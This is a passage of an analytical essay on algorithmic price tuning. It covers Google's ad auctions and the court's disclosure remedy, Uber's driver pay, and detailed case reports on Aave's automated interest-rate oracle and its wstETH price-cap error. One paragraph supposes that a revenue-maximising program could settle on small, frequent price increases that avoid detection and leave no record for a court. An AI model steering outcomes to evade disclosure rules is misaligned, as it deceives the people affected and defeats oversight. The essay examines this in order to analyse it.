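Experiments let an operator detect price effects that participants can't. Suppose an advertiser's average price per click varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 10%. If the advertiser compares the four weeks before a change with the four weeks after, the difference has a standard error of about 7%, so it can't distinguish a 5% increase from normal variation. Google could apply the change to 10,000 randomly chosen advertisers for one week and compare them with 10,000 others. If their fluctuations are independent, the standard error is about 0.14%, and the 5% increase is easy to detect. No advertiser would notice a 1% increase in any one month, but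 1% a month compounds to 12.7% over a year.

Google also changed who took part in each auction. Until 2014, advertisers could limit their ads to searches that matched their keyword exactly or with minor grammatical differences. Google withdrew that option, which raised prices by bringing more advertisers into each auction. Yahoo had raised revenue by changing a price floor, but adding bidders can raise revenue even without one.

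Google argued that its ability to adjust prices did not prove monopoly power, that advertisers had reasonable alternatives to its text ads, and that its changes to keyword matching were improvements. It has appealed, and MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its central claim that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The appeal may overturn the legal conclusion without changing much about the facts, since a company can raise prices through its auction rules whether or not it is legally a monopolist.

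The court ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions. Google objected that this was unnecessary and burdensome and might reveal trade secrets, and one of its executives testified that reporting every change could mean thousands of disclosures a year. Mehta partly agreed, and asked for rules that would cover launches, or changes that Google expects to raise a typical advertiser's prices by more than some threshold. He refused to bring back exact matching, partly because more than ten years had passed and advertisers now rely heavily on automated bidding.

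A tuner can avoid a threshold for each change by moving in small steps. If Google had to disclose only increases above 2%, it could raise prices by 1% twelve times a year and report nothing. A limit on the total change over a year would prevent this.

Human tuning by experiment leaves more evidence than learned tuning does. Google's employees wrote to each other about avoiding complaints from advertisers, and the court used such documents to find that the secrecy was intentional. A program that maximises revenue might also settle on small, frequent price increases because advertisers in its data react less to them. It could do so without representing the idea of hiding anything, and it would leave no messages for a court to read. The evidence would be the objective its designers chose and the records of what it tried.

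### Whose goal the numbers serve

In Medicare, the government sets the payment formula and loses when insurers exploit it. The government wants to pay what care would cost, but insurers can move the risk score away from that cost. Recording an extra diagnosis can raise the score without creating any value, like the distorted effort in the model of bonuses. The government and an honest insurer would both gain from a more accurate formula.

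Tuning may have done exactly what Uber and Google wanted. If Uber meant to earn more from each hour of driving, keeping £11.70 instead of £8.47 is a success. If Google meant to raise revenue, so are higher ad prices. A more accurate tuner would only help the companies take more from drivers or advertisers. The court's response to Google is consistent with this, because it did not change the pricing rules but gave advertisers information they can use to bid differently or spend their money elsewhere.

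The two kinds of failure can also occur together. If low pay eventually drives away so many drivers that passengers can't get a ride, a tuner that maximises this month's margin will have harmed Uber as well. The 2023 and 2024 records show no sign of such a shortage yet, since drivers were waiting longer for work.

It is also hard to tell how much of the change at Uber the tuner caused. The wide variation in Uber's share of fares can only come from the new pricing, since a fixed commission would take the same percentage of every trip. But hourly pay could have fallen under the old system too, if more people had become drivers or fewer had wanted rides. Binns and colleagues accept that their study design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting time.

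Uber's intentions are even harder to infer from payment records. Uber might take more from expensive trips to widen its margin or to subsidise cheap rides, and the data include trips on which it lost money. The increase in what it kept per hour favours the first explanation, though the pandemic and inflation make that evidence less certain. Settling the question would require Uber's objective function or its internal experiments.

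The effect on pay would be easier to establish. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London several months before it finished the rollout elsewhere in Britain, so for a while some drivers worked under the new system and others under the old one. Comparing how pay changed in the two groups would remove the effect of national influences such as inflation, but not local ones such as a wave of new drivers in London. However, Uber never announced when each region switched, and most of the drivers who shared their data worked in London.

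## Case report: Aave's automated interest rate in February 2026

Unlike Uber, which has not said what its pricing system maximises, Chaos Labs published the formula and objective behind the program it built to set interest rates on Aave. Anyone can also look up the program's changes on a public blockchain. Outsiders can therefore check much of what happened in its first serious test, although Chaos Labs kept some of the most important settings private.

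The program controlled slope2, the rise in the borrow rate above the kink. For WETH on Aave's main Ethereum market, slope2 was previously fixed at 20%. Chaos Labs called the program the Slope2 Risk Oracle. A risk oracle runs outside the blockchain, computes a risk setting and sends it to the protocol.

### The case against a fixed slope

Much of the WETH borrowed on Aave funds one kind of leveraged trade. Borrowers deposit tokens that represent staked ether, which is ether locked up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. They borrow WETH against those tokens, swap it for more of the same tokens, and repeat. The trade makes money as long as staking pays more than the loan costs. Chaos Labs' *Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* (2025) reports that this margin is often 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, with leverage of 5 to 10 times.

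Suppose someone puts up $100 and borrows $900 to hold $1,000 of staked ether, which yields 2.7% a year. At a borrow rate of 2.4%, they make $5.40 a year. At 9% they lose $54 a year, and at 22% they lose $171, or nearly half a percent of their $100 per day.

With a steep fixed slope, one withdrawal can cause a jump of that size. If a pool has 100,000 WETH in deposits and 92,000 on loan, its utilisation is exactly at a 92% kink. A withdrawal of 7,000 WETH would raise utilisation to 98.9%. With slope1 at 2.35% and slope2 at 20%, the borrow rate would rise from 2.35% to about 19.7%. Chaos Labs argued that borrowers react to this immediately, while new deposits arrive slowly. If many borrowers sell staked ether at once to repay their loans, its price can fall below that of ordinary ether, which weakens the collateral behind other people's loans.

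A large depositor might also cause the spike on purpose. If the depositor in the example started with 45,000 WETH, their interest would rise from about 970 WETH a year to a rate of about 7,400 a year during the spike, ignoring the protocol's cut. Chaos Labs described this tactic and reported that one investor controlled about 45% of Aave's pool of USDT, a token tied to the dollar. Talos' *Why is Aave's USDC utilization rate spiking* traces later spikes in another dollar pool to withdrawals by a single address, though the motive may not have been profit.

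### A slope that grows with time

Chaos Labs proposed to start with a low slope2 and raise it only while the pool stayed short of funds:

Above the kink: new slope2 = old slope2 × exp(k × overshoot × time)

Below the kink: new slope2 = old slope2 × exp(−λ × time)

Overshoot is (U − kink) ÷ (1 − kink), so it is 0 at the kink and 1 when the pool is empty. The constant k sets how fast slope2 grows and λ sets how fast it decays. A floor and a ceiling limit the result.

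Chaos Labs has not published k for WETH, but suppose it is 0.04 per hour and the overshoot stays at 0.5. A slope2 of 8% then grows to 10.2% after 12 hours, 12.9% after a day and 20.9% after two days. The extra interest is therefore small during a short squeeze but large for borrowers who don't respond to a long one.

This also makes a brief, deliberate spike less profitable. In the pool above, the same withdrawal at a slope2 of 8% would raise the rate to 9.3% instead of 19.7%. Once utilisation falls below the kink, slope2 no longer affects the rate, so a manipulator can't keep collecting extra interest, as they could in the attack that Chitra and colleagues analysed. A patient depositor who kept utilisation above the kink could still gain, because slope2 would keep growing.

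Aave's rules let the program change slope2 by at most 4 percentage points every 8 hours. LlamaRisk, commenting on the launch settings, suggested a limit of 6 to 8 points so that the program could respond decisively, and proposed starting with only a few pools. The automation began by cutting slope2 for WETH from 20% to 8%.

### What went into the calibration

Chaos Labs described two stages for choosing k and λ. It would first use simulations to discard every pair of values that left too high a risk of bad debt, meaning loans that the collateral no longer covers. From the remaining pairs, it would pick the one with the lowest score on a measure that penalises high borrow rates and large swings in them. In outline:

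minimise (penalty for high rates + penalty for variable rates), provided that the solvency risk stays below a limit

Suppose the limit on solvency risk is 1% and two pairs pass. The first has a risk of 0.3%, refills an empty pool in 10 hours and gives an average borrow rate of 12%. The second has a risk of 0.9%, takes 40 hours and gives an average rate of 7%. If their rates are equally variable, the method picks the second pair. It counts depositors' extra 30 hours of waiting only to the extent that the delay adds to solvency risk.

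Chaos Labs presented the strict limit as protection for depositors. It does protect them in one respect, because no saving for borrowers, however large, can justify a risk above the limit. But below the limit, making depositors safer or letting them withdraw sooner earns no credit.

Chaos Labs' *August 2025* (2025) reported that backtests showed smoother costs for borrowers. Like the offline study by Qu and colleagues, a backtest can't show how users would have reacted to rates that Aave never charged. The voting record of the Aave DAO, the body of token holders that governs the protocol, shows about 861,400 tokens in favour of the plan and 3 against.

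### Borrowers who react at thresholds

The formula works best if borrowers leave gradually as the rate rises. In its reply to the proposal, LlamaRisk (2025) suggested that borrowers instead tolerate rising costs until their trade is no longer profitable, then repay at about the same time. It tested this on repayments between June and late August 2025.

| Token | Borrow rate crossed | Extra repayments per hour |
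|---|---|---|
| WETH | 4% | 4,013 WETH |
| WETH | 6.5% | No significant effect |
| USDT | 7% | $12.1 million |
| USDT | 15% | $17.5 million |

If LlamaRisk is right, raising the WETH rate from 3% to 3.9% achieves little, and raising it far above 4% may mostly increase costs for borrowers who would stay anyway. LlamaRisk suggested setting the rate just above known thresholds, but it supported the automation.

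Its claim that the USDT figures prove borrowers react in waves is too strong. The rate passes these levels when a pool is running short, and whatever drained the pool may also have made people repay. The thresholds also change. LlamaRisk found that USDT borrowers' sensitivity changed from month to month, and WETH borrowers' break-even point depends on staking rewards. TokenLogic put the maximum basic reward at about 2.77% at the start of 2026, so the WETH threshold in February may well have been below 4%.

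### Two surges in nine days

In early February 2026, ether's price was volatile and borrowers across Aave faced liquidation. According to Chaos Labs, one investment firm had to unwind a position backed by more than 600,000 WETH, and other depositors also withdrew. LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) uses blockchain records to reconstruct what followed, with times in UTC.

| Time | Utilisation | Slope2 | Borrow rate |
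|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February, 07:00 | 92.53% | 8% | 2.88% |
| 6 February, 13:00 | 95.42% | 6.5% | 5.13% |
| 7 February, 03:00 | Above the 92% kink | 8.36% | n/a |
| 7 February, 11:00 | n/a | 9.75% | n/a |
| 14 February, 23:00 | 99.76% | 6.73% | 8.91% |
| 15 February, 02:00 | 99.85% | 6.73% | 9.01% |
| 16 February, 10:00 | Above the 94% kink | 9.15% | n/a |

After utilisation passed the kink, the program first cut slope2. At 95.42% utilisation, the borrow rate was 5.13%. It would have been 5.77% with a slope2 of 8%, and 10.9% with the old slope2 of 20%. Fourteen hours later, slope2 began to rise, peaking at 9.75%.

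At 15:00 on 7 February, Chaos Labs manually raised the kink to 94% and slope1 to 2.45%, using its powers as a risk steward, a role that allows limited changes without a vote. Utilisation was 93.82%, below the new kink, so the steep part of the curve no longer applied. By Aave's formula, the borrow rate fell from about 4.6% to 2.4%. The program's increase in slope2 from 8% to 9.75% had added only about 0.4 points at that utilisation, so the manual change affected borrowers much more than the automated one.

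Utilisation hovered around the new kink and settled below it by about 10 February. Slope2 then came down in steps, reaching 6.73% on 13 February. The next afternoon utilisation passed 94% again. Two large withdrawals followed, one of 69,378 WETH (about $139 million), and utilisation reached 99.85%. Slope2 did not change until 16 February, 43 hours after utilisation passed the kink.

At 99.85% utilization, hardly anyone else could have withdrawn a large sum. Chaos Labs later put the two-point move in the kink at about 62,000 ether, which implies a pool of roughly 3.1 million ether. A pool of that size would have had less than 5,000 WETH left, about a fourteenth of the largest withdrawal.

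### How high the rate could go

The curve's highest possible rate was slope1 plus slope2, since the base rate was zero. LlamaRisk compared three values of slope2, with slope1 at its new level of 2.45%.

| Slope2 | Maximum borrow rate | Borrow rate at 99.85% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 6.73% (actual) | 9.18% | 9.01% |
| 8% (launch value) | 10.45% | 10.25% |
| 20% (old fixed value) | 22.45% | 21.95% |

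The launch setting accounts for most of the gap between 9.18% and 22.45%. Keeping slope2 at 8% would have raised the maximum by 1.27 points, and restoring the old fixed value would have raised it by another 12 points.

Faster updates wouldn't have closed the gap in time either. During the earlier surge, slope2 grew by about 1.8% of its value per hour. At that pace, it would have risen from 6.73% to about 8.2% in the 11 hours between utilisation passing the kink and the peak on 15 February. LlamaRisk says a program that compounded from the start would have gone substantially higher still, apparently meaning above 22.45%. Aave's limit rules that out. Even starting from 8%, with a 4-point increase as soon as utilisation passed the kink and another eight hours later, slope2 would have been 16% at the peak and the maximum rate 18.45%.

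A program that starts with a low interest rate and raises it the longer a shortage lasts offers little protection against a sudden shortage. This weakness comes from sparing borrowers a rate spike, and it was part of the design that token holders approved.

### The charge and the reply

LlamaRisk said the program had departed from its published specification. It said Slope2 had fallen below its 8% floor, dropped when it should have risen, and gone days without a change. Chaos Labs replied on the same page that the cut to 6.5% was deliberate and that 8% had been a starting value, not an enforced minimum. Neither firm was neutral. Chaos Labs was defending its own product, and LlamaRisk took over the work within two months.

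Two of LlamaRisk's figures conflict with the times it reports. It says slope2 spent 125 consecutive hours below 8%, from 05:00 on 12 February to 10:00 on 16 February, but those times are 101 hours apart. A start on 11 February would give 125 hours, but LlamaRisk also reports that slope2 stayed at 9.75% for 97 hours after its peak, which lasts until noon on 11 February, so 101 hours fits the rest of its account better. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) repeated the 125-hour figure in March. LlamaRisk also puts the 9.75% peak at 20 hours after utilisation first passed the kink, but its own times give 28. Neither discrepancy changes the main finding, since slope2 was below 8% for more than four days.

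A reader of Chaos Labs' documents would reasonably have taken 8% to be the minimum slope2 for WETH. The 2025 proposal promised bounds on the borrow rate that "are enforced mechanically, not heuristically", and said slope2 would decay "toward its floor". The launch settings, which LlamaRisk quotes, set slope2 to "its minimum value in each market". *Introducing the Aave Slope2 Risk Oracle* gives slope2 as 8% for WETH and says it returns to its baseline when utilisation normalises.

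The proposal allowed Chaos Labs to recalibrate the floor at regular intervals through a documented process. But the cut to 6.5% came six hours into a shortage, and the list of posts in Chaos Labs' *February 2026* (2026) includes no announcement of it. LlamaRisk's account of what Aave's users had been told is therefore more convincing.

The blockchain record is consistent with Chaos Labs' claim that it reset the program, but can't prove that claim. Slope2 grew from 6.5% by about 1.8% an hour over 14 hours, then by 1.9% an hour over the following 8. The formula would produce roughly this growth if someone had restarted it at 6.5%. However, two intervals are little evidence, and a faulty floor followed by normal growth would look the same.

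The long gaps between changes had different causes. For most of the 97 hours at 9.75%, utilisation was close to or below the kink, so there was little reason for an increase. Chaos Labs said the program also skips very small changes, which might explain why slope2 didn't start to decay sooner.

Aave's limit on changes, which LlamaRisk suspected was holding the program back, doesn't explain the 43 hours in mid-February. The last change had come 28 hours before utilisation passed the kink, so the program was free to act. None of the changes for which LlamaRisk gives figures came near 4 points. The shortfall was also large enough to correct, since the program later made a change of 0.52 points, and growth at the earlier pace would have produced one that size in about four hours.

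Chaos Labs also said the gap arose because it had deliberately slowed the growth of slope2. New ether was waiting more than 60 days to start earning staking rewards, and staking yields were falling. Chaos Labs feared that higher rates would push leveraged borrowers to sell together. This is plausible, but the blockchain shows only the values the program sent, not whether the slowdown was planned.

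### Whether steeper rates would have helped depositors

Chaos Labs' strongest evidence is that, by its own account, the shortage caused no bad debt even though more than 600,000 ether left the pool from 2 February. LlamaRisk did not claim otherwise. But borrowers reduced their debt by only about 340,000 ether over the same period, so the pool's idle funds shrank by about 260,000. The adjustment was orderly for borrowers partly because it used up ether that depositors could otherwise have withdrawn.

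Chaos Labs had argued the opposite about a smaller market, a WETH pool on the Plasma blockchain, where the program wasn't running and slope2 was fixed at 8%. Utilisation there stayed between 99% and 100% for more than a day. *Adjustment of Slope 2 on Aave V3 Plasma* (Chaos Labs, 2026) called the maximum rate of about 10.5% "insufficient to induce timely deleveraging or attract fresh liquidity" and recommended raising slope2 to 14%. On the main Ethereum market, the maximum rate at the peak had been even lower, at 9.18%.

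The Plasma pool had only about 10,000 WETH before the withdrawals, so a wave of repayments there could hardly have moved the price of staked ether, though it might have on the much larger main market. Still, Chaos Labs meant 14% to approximate what its program would do under similar stress, but on the main market the program never went above 9.75% in the period LlamaRisk studied.

LlamaRisk's threshold analysis weakens its case for much higher rates. The WETH rate was already between 4.5% and 6.5% for much of the early surge and about 9% at the later peak. If most rate-sensitive borrowers leave at 4%, a rate of 22% might have brought in few extra repayments. The higher rate might have attracted deposits, but the analysis covered only repayments. Nobody ran a comparable pool at 20% during the same days, so the public data can't show how much sooner depositors would have been able to withdraw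 at a higher rate.

### Was it Goodhart's law?

This episode can reasonably be called proxy divergence. The calibration penalised high and variable borrow rates, and it accounted for depositors' ability to withdraw only through the solvency limit. In February, the episode would have scored well because the borrow rate never passed about 9% and no bad debt appeared. Yet the pool came within 0.15% of empty. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an outcome that the score left out got worse. On this reading, a faster or more accurate program with the same objective would have made the same trade-off.

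But this is an interpretation, and three things count against it. Chaos Labs did consider how long a shortage lasts when it defined the solvency limit, so it did not completely ignore depositors in the calibration. Goodhart's law also concerns proxies that someone optimises hard, and slope2 moved only between 6.5% and 9.75%. Above all, people made the choices that affected depositors most. They launched the program at 8% instead of 20% and moved the kink during a shortage. By Chaos Labs' account, they also chose the cut to 6.5% and the slower growth.

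The lower target rate that Chaos Labs had recommended in January was a sensible way to get more idle deposits borrowed, but it would also leave less spare money in the pool.

The evidence points more to a human judgement about whose discomfort mattered more than to a program exploiting a flawed score. Chaos Labs thought forced selling by borrowers was the greater danger, and it built that view into both the objective and its manual changes. Depositors may have agreed, since they could have lost money, not just time, if the price of staked ether had collapsed. If the choice was wrong, better optimisation would not have corrected it. LlamaRisk also could not rule out a simple error, because it never received the settings it needed to check.

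The missing records could show which of these explanations is right. If the method itself chose slow growth because borrowers scored better under it, even though the solvency limit allowed faster growth, that would support the Goodhart reading. If Chaos Labs' staff overrode the method's choice, they would be responsible. LlamaRisk asked for the values of k, λ, the floor and the ceiling, along with any manual overrides. Chaos Labs replied without giving any of the four values, but promised timely updates about future changes. A member of Aave's forum then asked again for a full account, including the exact settings in force.

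### Back to manual control

Chaos Labs left Aave in April 2026, and its exit plan switched off the interest-rate program. In *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026), LlamaRisk called the old arrangement a "closed-source black box". It cited the February episode and a price-cap error in March, and asked for a substantially larger budget to take over the work. It said it would set the affected parameters by hand until a more transparent system was ready.

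The people now in charge soon faced the same choice. On 18 April, an attacker borrowed WETH on Aave against unbacked tokens, and depositors rushed to withdraw. Ved (2026) found in *Inside the Microstructure of Aave Lending Markets* that about 350,000 ether of available funds had gone within two hours. The borrow rate rose from about 2.3% to 8.7%, but the pool stayed empty.

The stewards cut slope2 instead of raising it. The *rsETH Incident Report* (2026) by Aave's service providers records cuts to 3% on the main Ethereum market, which capped the borrow rate there at 5%, and to 1.5% on four other blockchains. The aim, according to an announcement in the forum thread *rsETH incident* (2026), was "keeping leveraged positions viable". Chaos Labs had made a similar argument in February. One user objected that the cut would make it even harder to withdraw money.

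The stewards had better reasons for low rates than Chaos Labs did in February, because some of the collateral had lost its backing and high interest could have pushed more borrowers into default. By May, holders of the affected tokens could redeem them again. LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026) recommended returning to the earlier rates, including on Mantle, a blockchain where the WETH pool was still empty. LlamaRisk expected the rise in Mantle's borrow rate from 3% to 10.5% to attract deposits and prompt repayments. On the main Ethereum market, it restored slope2 to 6%, its level just before the attack and two points below the floor that LlamaRisk had accused Chaos Labs' program of breaching.

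## Case report: Aave's price cap in March 2026

On 10 March 2026, a Chaos Labs program lowered the price at which Aave valued wstETH, a token that represents staked ether, and liquidators took about $26 million of collateral from borrowers whose loans were sound. LlamaRisk cited this price-cap error when it took over Aave's risk work. Chaos Labs published the main numbers, so the cause is much easier to establish than in the slope2 dispute a month earlier.

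### Why Aave caps the price of a staking token

Each wstETH converts into a growing amount of stETH, a token that stands for one staked ether. In March 2026 the ratio was about 1.229 and growing by 2% to 3% a year. Aave prices wstETH by multiplying the price of ether by this ratio, according to *Correlated-asset price oracle* by BGD Labs, the engineering firm that designed the cap.

Someone who can inflate the reported ratio can borrow more than their collateral is worth. Suppose an attacker deposits 1,000 wstETH, worth 1,229 ether, and makes the reported ratio ten times too high. Aave would value the deposit at 12,290 ether. If it lends up to 90% of that, the attacker can borrow about 11,000 ether and abandon the deposit.

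In a comment on BGD Labs' proposal, the founder of another staking project warned that two other tokens on Aave each had a reported ratio controlled by a single private key. He thought the holder of either key could steal more than $100 million. An attacker without a key might still inflate some ratios by donating assets to the contract behind a token.

BGD Labs' defence relies on the fact that honest staking rewards arrive slowly. Aave's contract stores a reference ratio and a reference date, and from these it computes the highest ratio it will accept:

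highest allowed ratio = reference ratio + (reference ratio × g) × years since the reference date

The growth rate g is the fastest yearly growth that Aave considers plausible. If the reported ratio is above the limit, Aave uses the limit instead. *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, Chaos Labs' 2025 proposal to automate the cap, lists g for wstETH as 9.68%.

Because g is well above real growth, the cap gets looser every year unless someone refreshes the reference. In April 2026, LlamaRisk (2026) found that the cap for wstETH on the Polygon blockchain was 13.84% above the true ratio, 803 days after its last refresh. Borrowers there could owe up to 93% of their collateral's stated value before liquidation. An attacker who pushed the price up to the cap could therefore owe 0.93 × 1.1384, or about 106%, of the collateral's true value.

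BGD Labs had recommended refreshing the reference ratios every month or two. The ratio for wstETH on the main Ethereum market dated from February 2024. Chaos Labs described the danger of old references in its proposal, which token holders approved in July 2025.

### The update of 10 March

The new program looked up the ratio from seven days earlier, which was about 1.2282. It was meant to store this as the reference ratio, with 3 March as the reference date. Using a week-old ratio makes it harder for someone to distort the reference by briefly distorting the ratio.

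The stored reference ratio was 1.1572. The new value was 6.1% higher, but the contract limited increases to 3% every three days. EtherWorld's *Aave Oracle Misconfiguration Triggers 345 ETH Liquidations* reports that the contract rejected the program's value at 11:46 UTC. The program then used a fallback its developers had prepared. It queried the contract for the highest ratio it would accept and submitted that ratio, which was 1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919.

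The contract had no such limit on the date, so the program moved it all the way to 3 March. This told the contract that wstETH had been at 1.1919 a week earlier, when in fact it had passed that level more than a year before. The formula then allowed only seven days of growth:

1.1919 + 1.1919 × 0.0968 × 7/365 = about 1.194

Chaos Labs put the resulting cap at roughly 1.1939. The table compares it with the cap before the update and the cap the program should have produced.

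| | Reference ratio | Reference date | Cap on 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.1572 | February 2024 | about 1.39 |
| Intended | 1.2282 | 3 March 2026 | about 1.230 |
| Stored | 1.1919 | 3 March 2026 | about 1.194 |

(The caps in the first two rows are calculations from the formula, with g at 9.68%.)

The true ratio was about 1.229. The intended cap would have been slightly above the market, as it should be, but the stored cap was 2.85% below the market. The rate limit kept the change in the reference ratio to 3%, but the cap fell by about 14% in one step because the new date removed two years of permitted growth.

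The 2025 proposal had suggested a different limit, of 5% every 14 days. That would have allowed a reference ratio of 1.2151 and a cap of about 1.217, still almost 1% too low.

One update affected both Aave's Core and Prime markets on Ethereum because, as the *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* had noted, they share a single price feed for wstETH.

### Sound loans, wrong price

A fall of 2.85% would not endanger an ordinary Aave loan. But many holders of wstETH use a setting called E-Mode, which allows much larger loans when the collateral and the borrowed token move together in price. Borrowers in the leveraged staking trade can therefore be liquidated after a small fall in the value of their collateral.

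Aave lets anyone liquidate a borrower's position when its health factor is below 1. The health factor is the collateral's value times a liquidation threshold, divided by the debt. Suppose a borrower has 1,000 wstETH as collateral, owes 1,150 ether and has a liquidation threshold of 95%.

- At the true ratio: 1,229 × 0.95 ÷ 1,150 = 1.015
- At the capped ratio: 1,193.9 × 0.95 ÷ 1,150 = 0.986

The borrower becomes eligible for liquidation even though the collateral is still worth 79 ether more than the debt. Chaos Labs reported that the error exposed E-Mode positions with a health factor below 1.0288 to liquidation. Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. Aave incurred no bad debt because the collateral was actually worth more than the loans.

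Liquidators profited because they received each wstETH at a price of 1.194 ether when it was worth 1.229. That difference of about 0.035 ether comes to roughly 384 ether across 10,938 wstETH. Liquidators also received the usual liquidation bonus. TokenLogic's *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) puts borrowers' losses at 382.76 ether from the wrong price and 129.72 from the bonus, or about 512 in total.

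Other totals in circulation measure different things:

| Reported figure | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|
| 345 ether | Liquidators' gains minus early recoveries |
| 499 ether | Liquidators' gains |
| 512 ether | Borrowers' losses, including about 13 ether that Aave took in fees |
| $1.03 million | Borrowers' losses in dollars, at about $2,000 per ether |
| $26 million to $27 million | All the collateral that liquidators took |

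Chaos Labs' founder gave the figure of 345 ether on the day, and EtherWorld repeated it as the amount users had lost, which understates their losses by a third. The $1.03 million figure comes from LlamaRisk, which in April also reported 47 wrongful liquidations and more than four hours of depressed prices. The 47 liquidations are consistent with the 34 accounts, because liquidators can take one borrower's collateral in several steps.

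### Whose mistake it was

Chaos Labs blamed a configuration problem that arose from "differing operational constraints at the smart contract level". In its account, the program had correctly calculated the right settings, but a contract limited one number and not the other. It said the incident did not reflect a flaw in the design of the cap or the program.

LlamaRisk replied that the contract's 3% limit was fixed and known, and that the program was supposed to compute updates that satisfied it. The program had produced settings inconsistent with the rules it operated under.

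EtherWorld's description of the fallback supports LlamaRisk's account. The developers must have known about the limit, since they wrote a procedure for handling it, but that procedure adjusted only the ratio and not the date. The repairs Chaos Labs described in a later reply also suggest that the fault was in the program. The program would in future set a date to match whatever ratio the contract allowed, and check that the resulting cap was above the current ratio before sending anything. For a reference ratio of 1.1919, a date about four months back would have produced the intended cap.

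Chaos Labs has a point about the contract, though. The obvious fix would have been to store 1.1919 with the date on which it was true, but according to LlamaRisk's description of the rules in April, the contract rejects dates more than 180 days old. It also checks that the reference ratio is no higher than the current ratio, but it does not check whether the resulting cap is below that current ratio.

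Forum members asked whether Aave could add a safeguard against such sudden falls. Chaos Labs answered that the cap must be able to be lower than the reported ratio, because that is how it rejects an inflated price. This argument is right when Aave reads a price, but it is weaker against a check that applies only when someone changes the settings, since rejecting a change would leave the old cap in force.

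Reference ratios more than a year out of date were common on Aave, though Chaos Labs also described the failure as a narrow edge case that required one. LlamaRisk's April proposal listed 21 that needed refreshing, and 17 of them needed to rise by more than 3%. The largest increase needed was 11.3%, for a staking token on the Avalanche blockchain. According to Goverland (2026), a site that tracks votes by token holders, Aave planned to use the program for yield-bearing tokens in all its markets. With the same fallback, the program would have repeatedly set the cap too low.

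### The program's first update

According to LlamaRisk, this was the first update the program had sent. Chaos Labs pointed to about two years of reliable operation by the cap and to thousands of updates by its other programs. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* quotes the Chaos Labs founder's count of over 1,200 batches of updates with "zero incidents". That record did not include this program. The first update was also the most likely to involve an old reference, because the program was built to replace old references.

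LlamaRisk said that because the failure was deterministic, anyone who ran the update on a copy of the blockchain would have seen it. Checking whether the new cap was above the current ratio would have been enough. Chaos Labs said it had a simulation engine and extensive tests, but that they did not cover this combination of an old reference and a limited update.

LlamaRisk had also missed the problem. It supported the plan to automate the cap in 2025, and its *Chaos Risk Agents* supported the framework for running such programs. LlamaRisk warned in 2025 that a cap below the true ratio would undervalue people's collateral, but the only consequence it mentioned was that they could borrow less. After the incident, it recommended checking what would happen if each program sent the most extreme values its limits allow. LlamaRisk complained that it could not inspect Chaos Labs' code, but it could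 have done this check before the launch using only the public contract.

### Why this was not Goodhart's law

The March incident was a mistake in the automation rather than a Goodhart failure, and it would have happened even with a perfect measure of what Aave wanted. The program looked up a ratio instead of searching for settings that scored well on a proxy. The ratio was correct, and nobody had manipulated it. The liquidators who profited only reacted to the wrong price, and the operator gained nothing from the error.

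The danger came from letting a program write its result directly into a live market. The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* gave the program's contract permission to change Aave's settings. According to LlamaRisk, manual changes at the time needed signatures from both Chaos Labs and BGD Labs, but no outside party had to review automated updates first. A more accurate forecast of staking rewards would have made no difference. Someone who compared 1.194 with 1.229 before the update took effect could have stopped it.

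### Moonwell's one-dollar ether

People can also approve a wrong price. In February 2026, an update at Moonwell, another lending protocol, caused a larger error with cbETH, a staking token issued by Coinbase. The token's dollar price should be its ratio to ether multiplied by ether's dollar price. The update left out the multiplication, so Moonwell treated the ratio, about 1.12, as the price in dollars. The market price was around $2,200.

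At that price, a liquidator could repay about a dollar of a borrower's debt and receive a whole cbETH, leaving the rest of the debt without collateral. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that liquidators took 1,096 cbETH and left Moonwell with $1.8 million of bad debt. Aave avoided bad debt a month later largely because its price was wrong by under 3%, while Moonwell's was wrong by more than 99.9%.

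The case drew attention because the code change named Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, alongside one of Moonwell's main developers. The credit shows that the model helped write the update, but not whether the model or the developer introduced the error, or whether the developer had told the model which unit to use for the price. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that a security auditor who first blamed the model later softened his criticism and said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake.

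Moonwell's trouble with prices began before this update, as it had also lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025 after mispricing a different asset. In February, the model helped write code that a person submitted, but it did not tune any parameters. The incident is therefore evidence about how Moonwell checked its code, but it is little evidence about language models that set parameters.

### Who paid

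Aave's managers cut the wstETH borrowing limit to one token in each of the two markets to contain the error on 10 March, then corrected the reference ratio by hand. Four days later, ACI and Chaos Labs' *Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* (2026) proposed restoring the old limits of 180,000 and 70,000.

TokenLogic proposed on 11 March that Aave's treasury repay the borrowers in full. Aave recovered about 142 ether from the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks and added the 13 ether it had earned in fees. BGD Labs then persuaded one of the traders involved to return 41.62 ether. This left the treasury to pay the remaining 316.94 ether, or roughly $630,000.

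The plan took no money from Chaos Labs, although the firm had written that it accepted responsibility for the update. One forum member supported repaying the borrowers but objected that if the treasury always pays for its contractors' mistakes, they have no financial reason to test their work. He wanted the responsible firm to repay the treasury, directly or through deductions from its fees. Another pointed out that Chaos Labs had stressed three times that there was no bad debt, even though the treasury would be paying much as if there had been some.

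### Who sets the parameters now

Chaos Labs announced its departure four weeks after the incident. It said that it had worked for Aave at a loss for three years and that a new version of the protocol would add to the work. It estimated that the job needed at least $8 million a year, compared with a budget of $3 million in 2025 and an offer of $5 million. The announcement did not mention the March error, and a forum member complained about the omission in reply.

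Aave Labs, which develops the protocol, gave its side of the negotiations in *Chaos Labs Is Leaving Aave*. It said it had refused requests to make Chaos Labs the only risk provider and to expand that firm's role in supplying prices. So the two firms disagreed about money and control, and there is no direct evidence that the price cap caused the split. In *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding*, yyctrader counted Chaos Labs as the third main contributor to leave in recent months, after BGD Labs and ACI, which had worked on governance.

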